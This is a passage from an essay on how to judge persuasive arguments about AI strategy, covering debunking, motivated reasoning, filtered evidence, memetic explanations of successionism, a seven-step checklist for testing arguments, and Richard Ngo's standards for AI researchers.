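A cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies his belief. Similarly, a critic who says "you only believe that because you work with these systems every day" might be describing a bias or relevant experience, and has to show which it is.

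A successful debunking argument shows only that a person isn't justified in holding a belief. The belief may still be true, and someone else may have good grounds for it. Kahane thinks debunking has most force when people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition, as they often do about values. Most of the race argument's premises are claims about the world that a reader can examine, but the judgment that losing to China would be as bad as extinction depends more on intuition, so where that intuition came from could matter more.

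Debunking can also undermine both sides of a dispute. Kahane recommends that before citing a distorting influence against someone else's belief, people should rule out that the same or a similar influence shaped their own. The philosopher Peter Singer has suggested that many people's views on euthanasia are left over from centuries of Christian dominance. Kahane replies that Nietzsche would have said the same of Singer's utilitarianism. A critic who attributes the race argument to the salaries at AI companies should ask what their own friends and employers would think if they accepted the argument.

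### Learning that something irrelevant influenced you

People usually learn that a bias may have played some part in a belief, and seldom that it fully explains the belief. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and he was disturbed that he probably did so because of where he had studied.

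In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses Cohen's case to ask when such a discovery should reduce a person's confidence. She defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. Such influences are everywhere, so they can't all be a reason for doubt. She proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments that led them to it.

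Vavova explains this with an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and find the data so compelling that you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email you to say that, for half the participants, the video contained hidden cues that primed them to misread the data in favour of pets. They won't tell you which half you were in. You can't just reply that pets clearly do help and that you were lucky to avoid the priming, because you would be relying on the judgment the email called into question.

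Vavova puts the chance that you were primed at about one half. It may be higher, because being convinced is evidence that you were primed. In her example, the data convinced everyone in the primed group. If it convinced only half of the others, two thirds of those convinced had been primed.

A researcher at an AI company may be in a similar position to Cohen. Suppose she notices that nearly all her colleagues accept the race argument, while equally able people elsewhere have read the same essays and mostly reject it. She can't dismiss the pattern by saying she was lucky to join the company that got it right. She needs some other reason to think her colleagues are better placed to judge, such as access to evidence that outsiders don't have. Outsiders who reject the argument need the same kind of reason.

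White argued that worries about irrelevant influences are really worries about disagreement, so learning that opinions line up with people's backgrounds gives no further reason for doubt. Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, disagrees. If opinions about a question are scattered at random, some people have presumably made a mistake, but if opinions match people's interests, it is more likely that people on both sides have reasoned towards the answer they wanted.

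Worsnip discusses an imaginary billionaire who has concluded, from fairly sophisticated arguments, that income tax is theft. The billionaire is sincere, and he thinks the same arguments should persuade people who aren't rich. But motivated reasoning is common and people can't detect it by introspection, so his sincerity doesn't rule it out. If unbiased reasoning had led him to the conclusion that suits him, that would be a coincidence. Worsnip concludes that the billionaire should become somewhat less confident that income tax is theft, without necessarily giving up the belief.

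The coincidence is harder to accept when it keeps happening. Worsnip gives the example of a judge who claims to follow only the original meaning of the law, but whose readings always fit her politics. In AI safety, some researchers similarly accepted that a careful company should enter the race, that using up spare computing power early would prevent a dangerous jump later, and that safety research needed the most capable models. There are serious arguments for each of these claims, but all three supported building AI, which is a reason to check each one more carefully.

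Other philosophers think only the arguments themselves should count. On their view, whether the billionaire should keep his belief depends only on whether the evidence supports it, not on whether it is convenient. This correctly describes an ideal reasoner, but it is little help to the billionaire, who already thinks the evidence supports him. He would apply the rule and keep his belief whether or not he was biased.

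Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which people have reason to worry about what influenced a belief but not enough reason to abandon it. He argues that they then have a reason to do something that would settle the worry. Before accepting a job offer, for example, a researcher could ask a well-informed critic to go through the argument for it with her.

### Evidence that someone has selected

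The source of an argument also matters when it controls which evidence the listener sees. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives the example of a coin that is biased two to one and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. According to Yudkowsky, the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which tosses to report. The figures below give the probability for three ways of choosing.

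| How the speaker chose what to report | Chance that the coin favours heads |
| --- | --- |
| Picked those three tosses before seeing any results | 89% |
| Wanted to report three heads, and would have done so whenever there were at least three | 59% |
| Reported every toss that came up heads | 6% |

The report is true in every row. In the bottom row it is strong evidence that the coin favours tails, because it implies the other seven tosses came up tails. In the middle row it is only weak evidence for heads, because even a coin that favours tails gives at least three heads in ten tosses about 70% of the time. A listener who ignores how the speaker chose will treat all three reports like the one in the top row.

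The same reasoning applies to arguments. In an earlier essay, *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky compared two people who write about which of two boxes contains a diamond. A curious inquirer studies the boxes before writing down a conclusion, so the conclusion depends on the boxes. A clever arguer sells his services to whichever box's owner bids more, writes down that this owner's box holds the diamond, and then looks for supporting evidence. Yudkowsky held that the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more.

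That is true of the conclusion but not of the case the arguer makes for it. The blog post *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) points out that making a convincing argument takes some work, and that an arguer with ordinary resources can't do it for many false claims. So a convincing case is usually at least slightly more likely if the claim is true.

How much it should change a listener's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Write $p$ for the listener's initial belief in the claim, $t$ for the chance that the source could make a compelling case if the claim is true, and $f$ for the chance that it could do so if the claim is false. After hearing a compelling case, the listener's belief should be

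$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true, then hears a compelling case for it from a skilled advocate. The advocate could make such a case 90% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1, so the listener's belief should rise only to about 33%. If the case came instead from a source who can make a compelling case 90% of the time for a true claim but only 10% of the time for a false one, the likelihood ratio would be 9, and the listener's belief should rise to about 79%. The listener might find the two cases equally convincing.

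| Source | Belief before | After a compelling case | After the source tries and fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled advocate (90% if true, 80% if false) | 30% | 33% | 18% |
| Source that rarely makes a false claim compelling (90% if true, 10% if false) | 30% | 79% | 5% |

A skilled advocate's failure is more informative than their success, because if someone who can usually make a good case for anything makes a poor one, there may have been nothing better to find. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes the same point with a statistical model in which each argument is a data point. If a listener knows that a speaker has left out the weaker arguments for a claim, hearing one that is still worse than expected can reasonably lower the listener's belief in the claim.

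Nobody has measured these rates for essays on AI strategy. A reader of *What Evidence Filtered Evidence* wanted to know which filters doctors, lawyers, parents and teachers typically apply to what they tell people. One could ask the same about AI companies and their critics. The persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that the rate for false claims can be high when listeners can't check the answer.

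### Selection without a clever arguer

Evidence can reach a reader through a filter even if every writer is honest. Suppose 100 people sincerely argue for the same claim, each with a different argument. Each argument has a 20% chance of being compelling if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. A reader who gives the claim a 30% chance of being true, and is then convinced by one argument picked at random, should raise that to about 63%.

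Now suppose that people pass on only the most compelling of the 100 arguments, and that this is the one the reader sees. If the claim is false, the chance that at least one argument is compelling is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

If the claim is true, the chance that the reader meets a compelling argument for it is almost exactly 100%. The chance is nearly as high if the claim is false, so meeting one should leave the reader's belief at about 30%. The calculation assumes that the arguments succeed or fail independently, and the effect would be smaller among writers who borrow from each other. It still shows why a widely shared argument deserves less trust than an equally convincing one that a reader came across by chance.

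Repetition can mislead readers in a similar way. A listener who starts at 30% should move to about 58% if ten skilled advocates each worked out a compelling case independently, but only to about 33% if all ten are repeating the same essay, because the listener has then heard only one case. Many AI researchers read the same essays, so a newcomer who hears the race argument from ten colleagues should perhaps end up much closer to 33% than to 58%.

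### What checking can fix

These discounts apply when a reader treats being convinced as evidence, but not when the reader has checked the premises independently. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who can look at the box can add up the signs without relying on the clever arguer. Similarly, if a reader confirms from trade data and company accounts that China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, it no longer matters that an AI company told them so first.

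A premise that rests on the source's word should still be discounted, and it can limit confidence in the whole argument. Suppose that a reader has checked four of the race argument's five premises and is certain of them. Their only evidence for the fifth, that the rival will keep up its pace whatever happens, is that a skilled advocate made it sound convincing, which has raised their belief in it from 30% to 33%. They should then put the chance that all five premises are true at only about 33%. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

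Checking what a source has said also doesn't reveal what it has left out. If an argument is valid and the reader has confirmed every premise, the conclusion is true regardless of any omissions. But omissions matter when a premise is a judgment based on many pieces of evidence, such as the claim that American laboratories would be safer than Chinese ones. Anthropic supports that claim with figures on how often models comply with malicious requests. A reader can confirm the figures, but would also need to know whether other comparisons suggest the opposite.

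Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments. People who are annoyed by an argument usually know the subject already, including the best points on their own side. They have no reason to assume that the speaker is hiding further evidence for their view, so they have to deal with the evidence in front of them. Selection is a much better reason for caution when someone is hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side, such as a new employee who learns about AI strategy at an AI company or a student who learns about it from a campaign to stop AI.

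### "That is only a memetic hazard"

Several readers of Kulveit's essay on successionism objected to his explanation that people welcome the idea of AI replacing humanity because it relieves an inner conflict. One wrote that a similar explanation could apply to people who fear AI, and mentioned economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that part of the appeal is the feeling of having a secret, high-stakes insight. The reader thought this might partly explain some people's fear but wasn't the main reason most thoughtful people worry. If it were, the reader added, we would be right to distrust their belief.

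Another reader was harsher, calling it "a very old refrain" to say that an idea spreads because it is convenient for one's enemies. The reader argued that words like "memetics" give this explanation scientific authority without any work that could prove it wrong. The reader found the spread of ideas fascinating, but thought almost everyone who takes up the subject wants a scientific reason why their opponents are mistaken.

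Kulveit replied that he didn't think most ideas spread by relieving inner conflict. Many, such as the rule that drivers stop at a red light, spread because they are useful. He considered successionism a special case because it doesn't help anyone predict events, build things or cooperate, so something else has to explain its spread. He also doubted that careful reasoning explains it. He argued that ethics and the far future are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and said that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had in mind.

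This is a reasonable answer to the charge that his method fits every view equally well, because he gives a reason why false ideas should be unusually easy to defend on this subject. In the calculation above, this amounts to claiming that $f$ is high. But the same is true of many claims about AI strategy, including the race argument and some arguments against it, and it may be true of theories about why ideas spread. And when he says that philosophers find clear mistakes in successionist arguments, he relies on their judgment of the arguments, which would count against successionism even if nobody knew how it had spread.

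Kulveit agreed that the set of ideas around AI risk is "also somewhat strange and interesting". He said he had similar concerns about the spread of AI doom and had many notes on it, but was nowhere near a draft. He had written about successionism first partly because others had already written well about doom. Pessimists might also find relief in what they believe. Another reader wondered whether near-certainty of doom might be a comfortable belief for them, since more bad news would hardly hurt and they wouldn't have to feel that humanity's survival depended on their own efforts.

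Kulveit also remarked that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of what the ideology is. If he is right, people should be wary of their reactions to such explanations. An explanation that would make a true belief feel nearly as doubtful as a false one is itself a persuasive argument with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

A memetic explanation can still be wrong about a particular person. One reader defended handing the future to AI because humanity might destroy itself anyway, and AI would at least keep intelligence alive in the solar system. The reader said they didn't work in AI and so didn't have the temptation Kulveit described. A single case doesn't refute a claim about what spreads in a population, but Kulveit's explanation is no reason to dismiss this reader's argument. Kulveit also replied to successionism on its merits in an appendix.

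The same calculation applies to the charge that an argument is a memetic hazard. Suppose a critic would call an argument for building AI a memetic hazard 90% of the time if it was wrong and 80% of the time if it was right. A listener who thought the argument had a 30% chance of being right should lower that only to about 28% after hearing the charge. If the critic also treats every defence of the argument as a further symptom, they would make the charge whether the argument was right or wrong, so it would give the listener no reason to change their estimate.

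The charge is more informative when the critic gives a specific reason the argument would have spread even if it were false, and when the listener has been relying on its popularity or on their own feeling of conviction. If a colleague says the company must race because everyone serious in the field agrees, the critic can fairly reply that the argument is flattering to people who accept it and would probably be popular even if it were false. But if the colleague says a rival's system would be twice as likely to cause a catastrophe, and explains why, the critic has to answer with evidence about the rival.

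## How can one test a compelling argument?

Someone who has just met a persuasive argument for doing something drastic can check it in seven steps:

1. Restate the argument as premises, without its author or its rhetoric.
2. Mark which premises you can check and which rest on someone's word.
3. Swap the actors, and ask whether a rival could use the same argument.
4. Build the best case for the opposite conclusion.
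5. Write down your cruxes (beliefs that would change your decision if they changed) and some dated predictions.
6. Ask someone with no stake in the answer to judge.
7. Demand more evidence if the act is irreversible or if it pays you.

The easiest steps come first because they often settle the question. The predictions and the judge come before the decision because afterwards a person has a choice to defend. Psychologists have tested several of the steps separately, mostly on questions much easier than AI strategy, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure.

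### Restate the argument and sort its premises

A long essay can persuade by the number of its claims, as the experiments on AI persuasion suggest, but most of those claims usually don't affect the conclusion. Listing only the premises the conclusion depends on removes the rest and makes it easier to notice when a word changes meaning partway through, as "inevitable" often does in the race argument.

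A person who dislikes a conclusion will tend to summarize the argument for it unfairly, with weak premises. One remedy is to show the listed premises to someone who accepts the argument and ask whether they would endorse the list.

Putting a probability on each premise is often sobering. If an argument needs five premises and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is

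$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%.$$

But this method can be abused. A critic who splits the same argument into ten premises and gives each 80% gets a product of 11% without any new evidence. Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier premises being true, and the conclusion may also be true for a reason that isn't on the list.

The next step is to separate the premises a reader can check from those that rest on testimony. A few relevant facts can be more useful than a detailed general impression. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes an analysis of more than 100,000 decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. A model that used only a defendant's age and record of missed court dates predicted future missed dates better than the judges' decisions did, although the judges could consider much more. Those researchers could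 tell which facts mattered because courts record who turns up. Nobody has a comparable record of AI races, so a reader has to guess which premises matter most. It is better to start with the premise that would most weaken the argument if it were false than with whatever is easiest to look up, which is what people tend to check.

### Swap the actors and argue the other side

Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first. Someone at Google could have said the same about OpenAI, and Anthropic's staff have talked about beating OpenAI. If four companies each believe they are the most careful, at least three are wrong. An argument that every competitor can make with equal sincerity can't show which of them is safest.

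One of the four may still be right, but the company needs evidence its rivals couldn't also produce, such as better results from a tester who examined all four. A reader who dismisses the claim because "everyone says that" makes the opposite mistake by ruling out a real difference.

Psychologists have tested a similar swap, in which people imagine that the evidence had come out the other way. In *Considering the opposite: A corrective strategy for social judgment* (Lord, Preston and Lepper, 1984), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. People in this situation usually find more faults in the research they disagree with. The psychologists told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's quality the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The question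 reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave a similar result. The two experiments together had only about 150 participants.

Asking people to be fair probably did little because they already think they are being fair. The question gives them something specific to do. For example, a reader of an essay on AI can ask, "If this chart had shown China far ahead instead of far behind, would I have looked for problems with how the author made it?"

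Later researchers have used "consider the opposite" against several other biases. Axt and To review experiments in which it reduced hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the answer all along, and overconfidence about trivia. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that the experts they tested were also less influenced by a suggested number after listing arguments against it. In another experiment, people estimated quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, then guessed what somebody who disagreed with them would say. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first guess.

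Considering the opposite often has only a modest effect. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, participants who had seen a high starting score rated a supplier's costs at 6.21 on average, compared with 5.75 if they had first considered the opposite. Considering the opposite also lowered their stated chance of using the supplier again from about 74% to 68%, but hardly changed their ratings of its service. Where there was an effect, it was about 0.3 standard deviations, which is enough to change a close decision but not a strong conviction.

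Considering the opposite can also backfire. One explanation for why it works is that people judge an outcome more likely when they find it easy to imagine. If they struggle to think of reasons against a conclusion, they may decide there aren't any. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported in 2002 that people who tried to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people who listed two. Axt and To describe an experiment in which considering an alternative helped only when people found it plausible. Three good reasons are therefore a better target than a long list. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes an exercise in which participants learn that a study they have read was invented, then write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis, with one example to get them started.

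Researchers can test an argument by working with someone who disagrees with it, because a real opponent is harder to satisfy than an imagined one. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides design or analyse a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Daniel Kahneman reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising once people earned about $75,000 a year, while Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it kept rising. They worked on the conflict together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and in 2023 the three reported that happiness keeps rising with income for most people but levels off among roughly the unhappiest fifth. This worked partly because they had data that could settle the question. The evidence for adversarial collaboration is mostly examples like this one rather than experiments comparing it with ordinary research.

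### Write down what would change your mind

People tend to change their criteria to fit the conclusion they prefer, without noticing. A recruiter may decide that experience or education matters most depending on which favors the candidate he already prefers. Axt and To cite a hiring experiment in which participants showed no gender bias when they committed to their criteria before judging the applicants. A researcher can also commit in advance. Before accepting an argument for racing a rival, for example, they can write, "I would reject this if the rival slowed down when we did."

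The crux has to be something the person might actually find out. "I would stop if our work turned out to be harmful" fails because it doesn't specify what would count as harm. Altman's 2023 promise about changing OpenAI's plans had the same fault.

A dated prediction turns a crux into something that other people can score. For a yes-or-no event, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

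$$(f - o)^2.$$

Here $f$ is the stated probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% to everything always gets 0.25, so a person whose average is above 0.25 would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

The best evidence that practice with such scores helps comes from forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team of thousands of volunteers who forecast political and economic events. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course that took less than an hour and taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that the trained forecasters' Brier scores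 were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters in each of the four years. An improvement of that size would lower an average score of 0.20 to about 0.18.

Most of the tournament questions resolved within a year or so, and forecasters learned how they had done. Weather forecasters get even faster feedback, and Axt and To note that they predict rain remarkably well. Yet in another study, weather forecasters were more overconfident than university students about general knowledge, and often claimed to be 100% sure. A good record on elections may therefore be weak evidence of good judgment about what happens after AGI.

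Cruxes can also fail to settle a disagreement, even when people look hard for them. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study, and the participants expected one of the best questions they found to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20. This suggests that a few dated predictions are unlikely to show soon who is right about AI.

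Someone deciding about a particular job or release can test a compelling argument by asking narrower questions about what it predicts. They may well learn by next summer whether a rival launched its model on the date everyone predicted, though nobody will know by then whether AI causes a catastrophe. The prediction must be less likely to come true if the argument is wrong. "AI systems will keep improving" is not a useful test, because people on both sides expect it.

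### Ask someone with nothing to gain

According to *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, people are better at avoiding the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, when they estimate the time someone else will need. An outsider also has no job offer that depends on the answer.

Having to explain a decision may help even if the listener says nothing. In an experiment described by Axt and To, groups chose an employee for a home for young offenders, using information on 16 attributes of each applicant. Groups that expected to write a letter explaining their reasoning considered more of the attributes and applied them more consistently. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that this kind of accountability works best when people don't know what their audience thinks. If they know, they often just say what the audience wants to hear.

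How a person asks for a second opinion can affect the answer. "Here is why I'm taking this job, what do you think?" invites a friend to be kind. It is better to present the premises and the best opposing case without revealing which side one prefers. The person should also decide whom to ask before hearing any opinions, or they can keep asking until somebody agrees.

The main difficulty is finding a judge who is both informed and impartial. People who understand AI well mostly work in the field, so they have friendships, funding or reputations that depend on the answer, and people without those ties may not know enough. Two judges with opposite interests may be the best available substitute. If a researcher at an AI company and a campaigner against the companies both think a premise is weak, bias is unlikely to be the reason they agree.

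### Raise the bar for permanent or profitable acts

When an act can't be undone, waiting has a value of its own. Suppose a researcher thinks that publishing a method has a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. If the good counts as 1 and the harm as −1, publishing now is worth $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ on average. If she instead waits for a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and publishes only if the result is favourable, she has a 48% chance of publishing and doing good and an 8% chance of publishing and doing harm, which is worth $0.48 - 0.08 = 0.4$ on average. Even if the delay reduces that value by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.36, almost twice as much as publishing now.

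Waiting has an advantage only because publication is permanent. If she could withdraw the method as easily as she published it, she could publish at once and take it back after a bad result. Waiting also has no advantage if no useful information will arrive, or if the delay would do great harm. Always asking for one more test is another way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

An argument should also meet a higher standard when the person judging it would earn money by acting on it, because the money gives them a reason to misjudge the evidence. In the lawsuit experiment described earlier, students showed this bias even though they lost money by guessing badly. Axt and To conclude that paying people for accuracy does little to remove biases in judgment, especially where the right method is unclear. So a bonus for good forecasts won't cancel out the bias created by a large salary.

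The standard can be a simple margin, such as requiring the expected benefit to be at least twice the expected harm. A decision that only just favours the better-paid option would then fail. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit also recommends getting used to the underlying tension, for example by going into nature or sitting with the feeling. A person who can tolerate leaving the question unresolved for a week has less need for an argument that settles it.

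### Do these habits last?

A checklist is useful only if people remember to use it. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) searched for studies of whether training against biases still works later and in other situations. Of 52 candidate studies, 12 measured the effects at least two weeks after the training, and only one of those tested whether people applied the lesson to a realistic task outside the training.

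Eleven of the 12 studies used games or videos. In most of these, people who had played the games were still less biased at a later test, often after eight weeks, and games worked better than videos. Some of the games also reduced the bias blind spot. These results are more encouraging than those of the lawsuit experiment, in which students read about self-serving bias and saw it only in their opponents. Players committed the error during the game and were then told about it, which may be why the games worked better than a warning.

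The one study that tested a realistic task gave business students a case in which people often pick an inferior solution because it confirms their first idea. Students who had already done the training were 19% less likely to pick it. Korteling and colleagues still found insufficient evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life. There were few studies, and many used similar games and covered the same few biases, so it is still unclear whether the training works.

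Another approach is to teach people manipulation tricks before they meet them. Psychologists call this inoculation, because it exposes people to a weakened dose of a trick along with a warning and a rebuttal. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five short videos about emotional language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, viewers became better at recognising the tricks and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. A field study on YouTube with 22,632 people also found better recognition.

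False dichotomies are the most relevant of these to the race argument, which often offers a choice between building AI and letting a worse actor build it. But in ordinary life nobody asks the viewer to look for a trick, as someone does in a test. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation had a limited benefit in helping people notice emotional manipulation unprompted and stop engaging with it. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) got a better result with a simulated feed and 2,430 people in Britain. Inoculation reduced engagement with misinformation more than labels marking posts as false did.

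All this research concerns crude manipulation in short posts. A well-argued essay by a sincere colleague may contain none of the five tricks, and a reader who has learned to spot them could trust it more as a result. A reader can at least use a written checklist without first noticing that something is wrong.

### When one cannot refute the argument

Finding no mistake in any of the seven steps doesn't mean a person should act on the argument. In Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), a friend in business complains that he can't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, that is, of accepting a conclusion once they have seen a valid argument for it. Alexander replies that most people are right not to have this skill.

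Alexander had learned this from reading books of fringe ancient history, including Immanuel Velikovsky's theory that Venus was once a comet whose near misses caused disasters described in the Bible. Velikovsky seemed obviously right. Then Alexander read a rebuttal, which seemed obviously right too, and then a reply to the rebuttal, which persuaded him again. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in this subject, so feeling convinced by an argument was no evidence that it was right. He decided to trust the archaeologists instead.

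"Learned helplessness" originally described animals that stop trying to escape after repeated shocks they can't avoid. Alexander uses the phrase favourably, to say that a person who has often lost arguments to people who were wrong can sensibly stop letting arguments decide what they do. He contrasts terrorists, who may take an ideology's logic more seriously than its other followers do, with responsible doctors, who wait for trials before prescribing a drug, even if there is a plausible story about how it works.

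This policy works only if there is somebody better to trust. Archaeologists can check claims against excavations and a long record of findings, but AI strategy has no such profession, and the people with the most relevant experience often work for the AI companies. Someone who defers to them ends up accepting the race argument on their authority. Alexander's refusal to treat his own conviction as a reason to act is still useful.

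*Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues for a similar rule on evolutionary grounds. Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they would use power for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. If so, the thought "it would be best for everyone if I took charge" is poor evidence that it would be. He describes people as running on "corrupted hardware", and recommends a rule that sounds contradictory: for everyone's sake, people should refuse to cheat their way to power even when their having it would benefit everyone.

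The wording matters to him because if the rule only forbade seizing power when it *seemed* beneficial, a would-be ruler could answer that in his case it really was beneficial. The rule has to hold even then, since biased conclusions feel like plain facts to the person who reaches them.

Yudkowsky defends the prohibition by its consequences rather than as right in itself. He thinks people who keep it will do less harm than people who rely on their biased judgment in each case. He accepts that minds with the opposite bias would need the opposite rule. For example, if they overestimated how much their own breathing harmed others, they would need a rule telling them to breathe anyway. His evolutionary explanation is speculative, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that people misjudge cases in which they stand to gain, which the bias experiments support.

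These rules would also block unusual conclusions that are correct. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, concluded that doctors were carrying something deadly from corpses to women in childbirth. He had no accepted theory to explain it, and most experts disagreed. After he made doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, deaths in his clinic fell from about 18% of patients in April to about 2% in June. A doctor who refused to act on surprising arguments would not have tried this, and more women would have died. The early warnings about AI were also surprising arguments, and people who dismissed such arguments on principle missed them.

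Whether to act on surprising arguments depends on how often they are right and how much is at stake. If one in ten is right, acting on all of them does more good than harm only when a correct one does more than nine times as much good as a wrong one does harm. Semmelweis's argument for handwashing easily met this standard, because washing hands would have done little harm if he had been wrong, and he could have stopped if it didn't work.

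The rules make most sense as limits on particular acts, not on belief or investigation. Someone persuaded that AI is dangerous can study the problem, publish their reasons and ask others to check them without breaking either rule. Founding a company to build AI first is very different, because the founder gains power and can't later undo the effect on competitors. A fixed prohibition will still sometimes be wrong in a case like this, but Yudkowsky answers that people trust themselves to recognise the exceptions far too often.

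"Do not act" can also be ambiguous, because declining to act has consequences too. If a hospital already uses a treatment, either stopping or continuing it could count as the act. The rules help most when one option, such as lying to a regulator, clearly breaks an ordinary moral norm, and least when someone is choosing between two ordinary jobs.

Geoffrey Irving, who built language models at OpenAI and DeepMind, seems to have set an argument aside without rejecting it. When he left for the British government's AI institute, he wrote that he had hoped the safety benefits of working inside the companies would outweigh the harm from faster progress. He still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

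### Ngo's standards and the price of restraint

In *What just happened?*, Ngo proposes three standards for people whose work affects AI. He begins with an analogy to a stock market bubble, in which an adviser says the whole market is overpriced but offers to invest your money while prices rise and sell before they fall. You should be very sceptical, because everyone else is trying to do the same, and their decisions depend on one another. Buying also makes the bubble bigger. Ngo thinks arguments for speeding AI up a little now to do some good later are usually of this kind, and he doesn't trust himself to judge them.

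His first standard is to choose as if for many people, because others may copy a respected researcher or reach the same decision independently by thinking in the same way. He adds that underestimating one's influence is a worse mistake than overestimating it, since one's actions then matter much more than expected. A person who chooses as if for everyone in their position would be less likely to race "because we're the good guys", or to join a company they think unethical in order to reduce its harm.

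One can ask what would happen if everyone who found the argument convincing, and was in roughly the same situation, acted on it. This can reveal effects that the swap of actors can miss. One researcher joining a laboratory may have no visible effect, but a hundred doing so can create a competitor. The question is limited to these people because extending it to everyone gives absurd results. If everyone became a nurse there would be no farmers, but that is no reason for anyone to avoid nursing. Ngo admits that the principle is blunt, especially for people in unusual situations, but advises people to apply it too often rather than too seldom.

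The second standard is to publish one's cruxes, then either admit when events have disproved them or say openly that they have changed. Ngo wants individuals to do this, because a group statement lets everyone avoid responsibility. For example, he argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when Anthropic began to advance them. Ngo himself commits to the view that research is robustly valuable when it aims at deep scientific understanding and is done by people of high integrity, and he asks readers to watch whether he sticks to it. By the standard of the forecasting tournaments, this is a poor crux because no event on a particular date would show that he had broken it.

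Ngo's third standard is to be willing to give up money, prestige or power. MIRI, for instance, made its research private by default because it worried about advancing AI capabilities, which did some damage to its reputation. Ngo warns against taking generosity as a sign of integrity, and cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who promised to give his fortune away and was later convicted of fraud. He considers it much better evidence when someone criticises powerful people and few others around them do.

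Kulveit answered that these standards are harder to live by than Ngo suggests, partly because restraint earns no credit, as his own group had found. He also pointed out that Ngo praises Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left on principle and then warned the public about the risks. Kulveit argued that, by Ngo's own reasoning, an even more far-sighted Kokotajlo would never have joined, but then he would have had trouble getting noticed and Ngo would not be citing him. Kulveit added that Ngo also owes part of his audience to having worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

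This is a serious problem for the third standard. If people earn a reputation for integrity by leaving powerful institutions, an ambitious person has a reason to join one first. The field will then hear mostly from people who joined and left, and may conclude that joining is the way to become useful. Kulveit would rather change what the field rewards.

One modest way to do that would be to make restraint visible. A group that decides not to publish an idea could leave a dated, sealed description of it with a trusted outsider, who would open it once someone else had published the idea. Funders could then see which groups had held back and for how long. This would not help with the hardest cases, such as the person who never took the job, and groups might be tempted to deposit every half-formed idea. Ngo's second standard also becomes easier to keep if funders care about it, since publishing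 a crux takes little effort.

### A job offer

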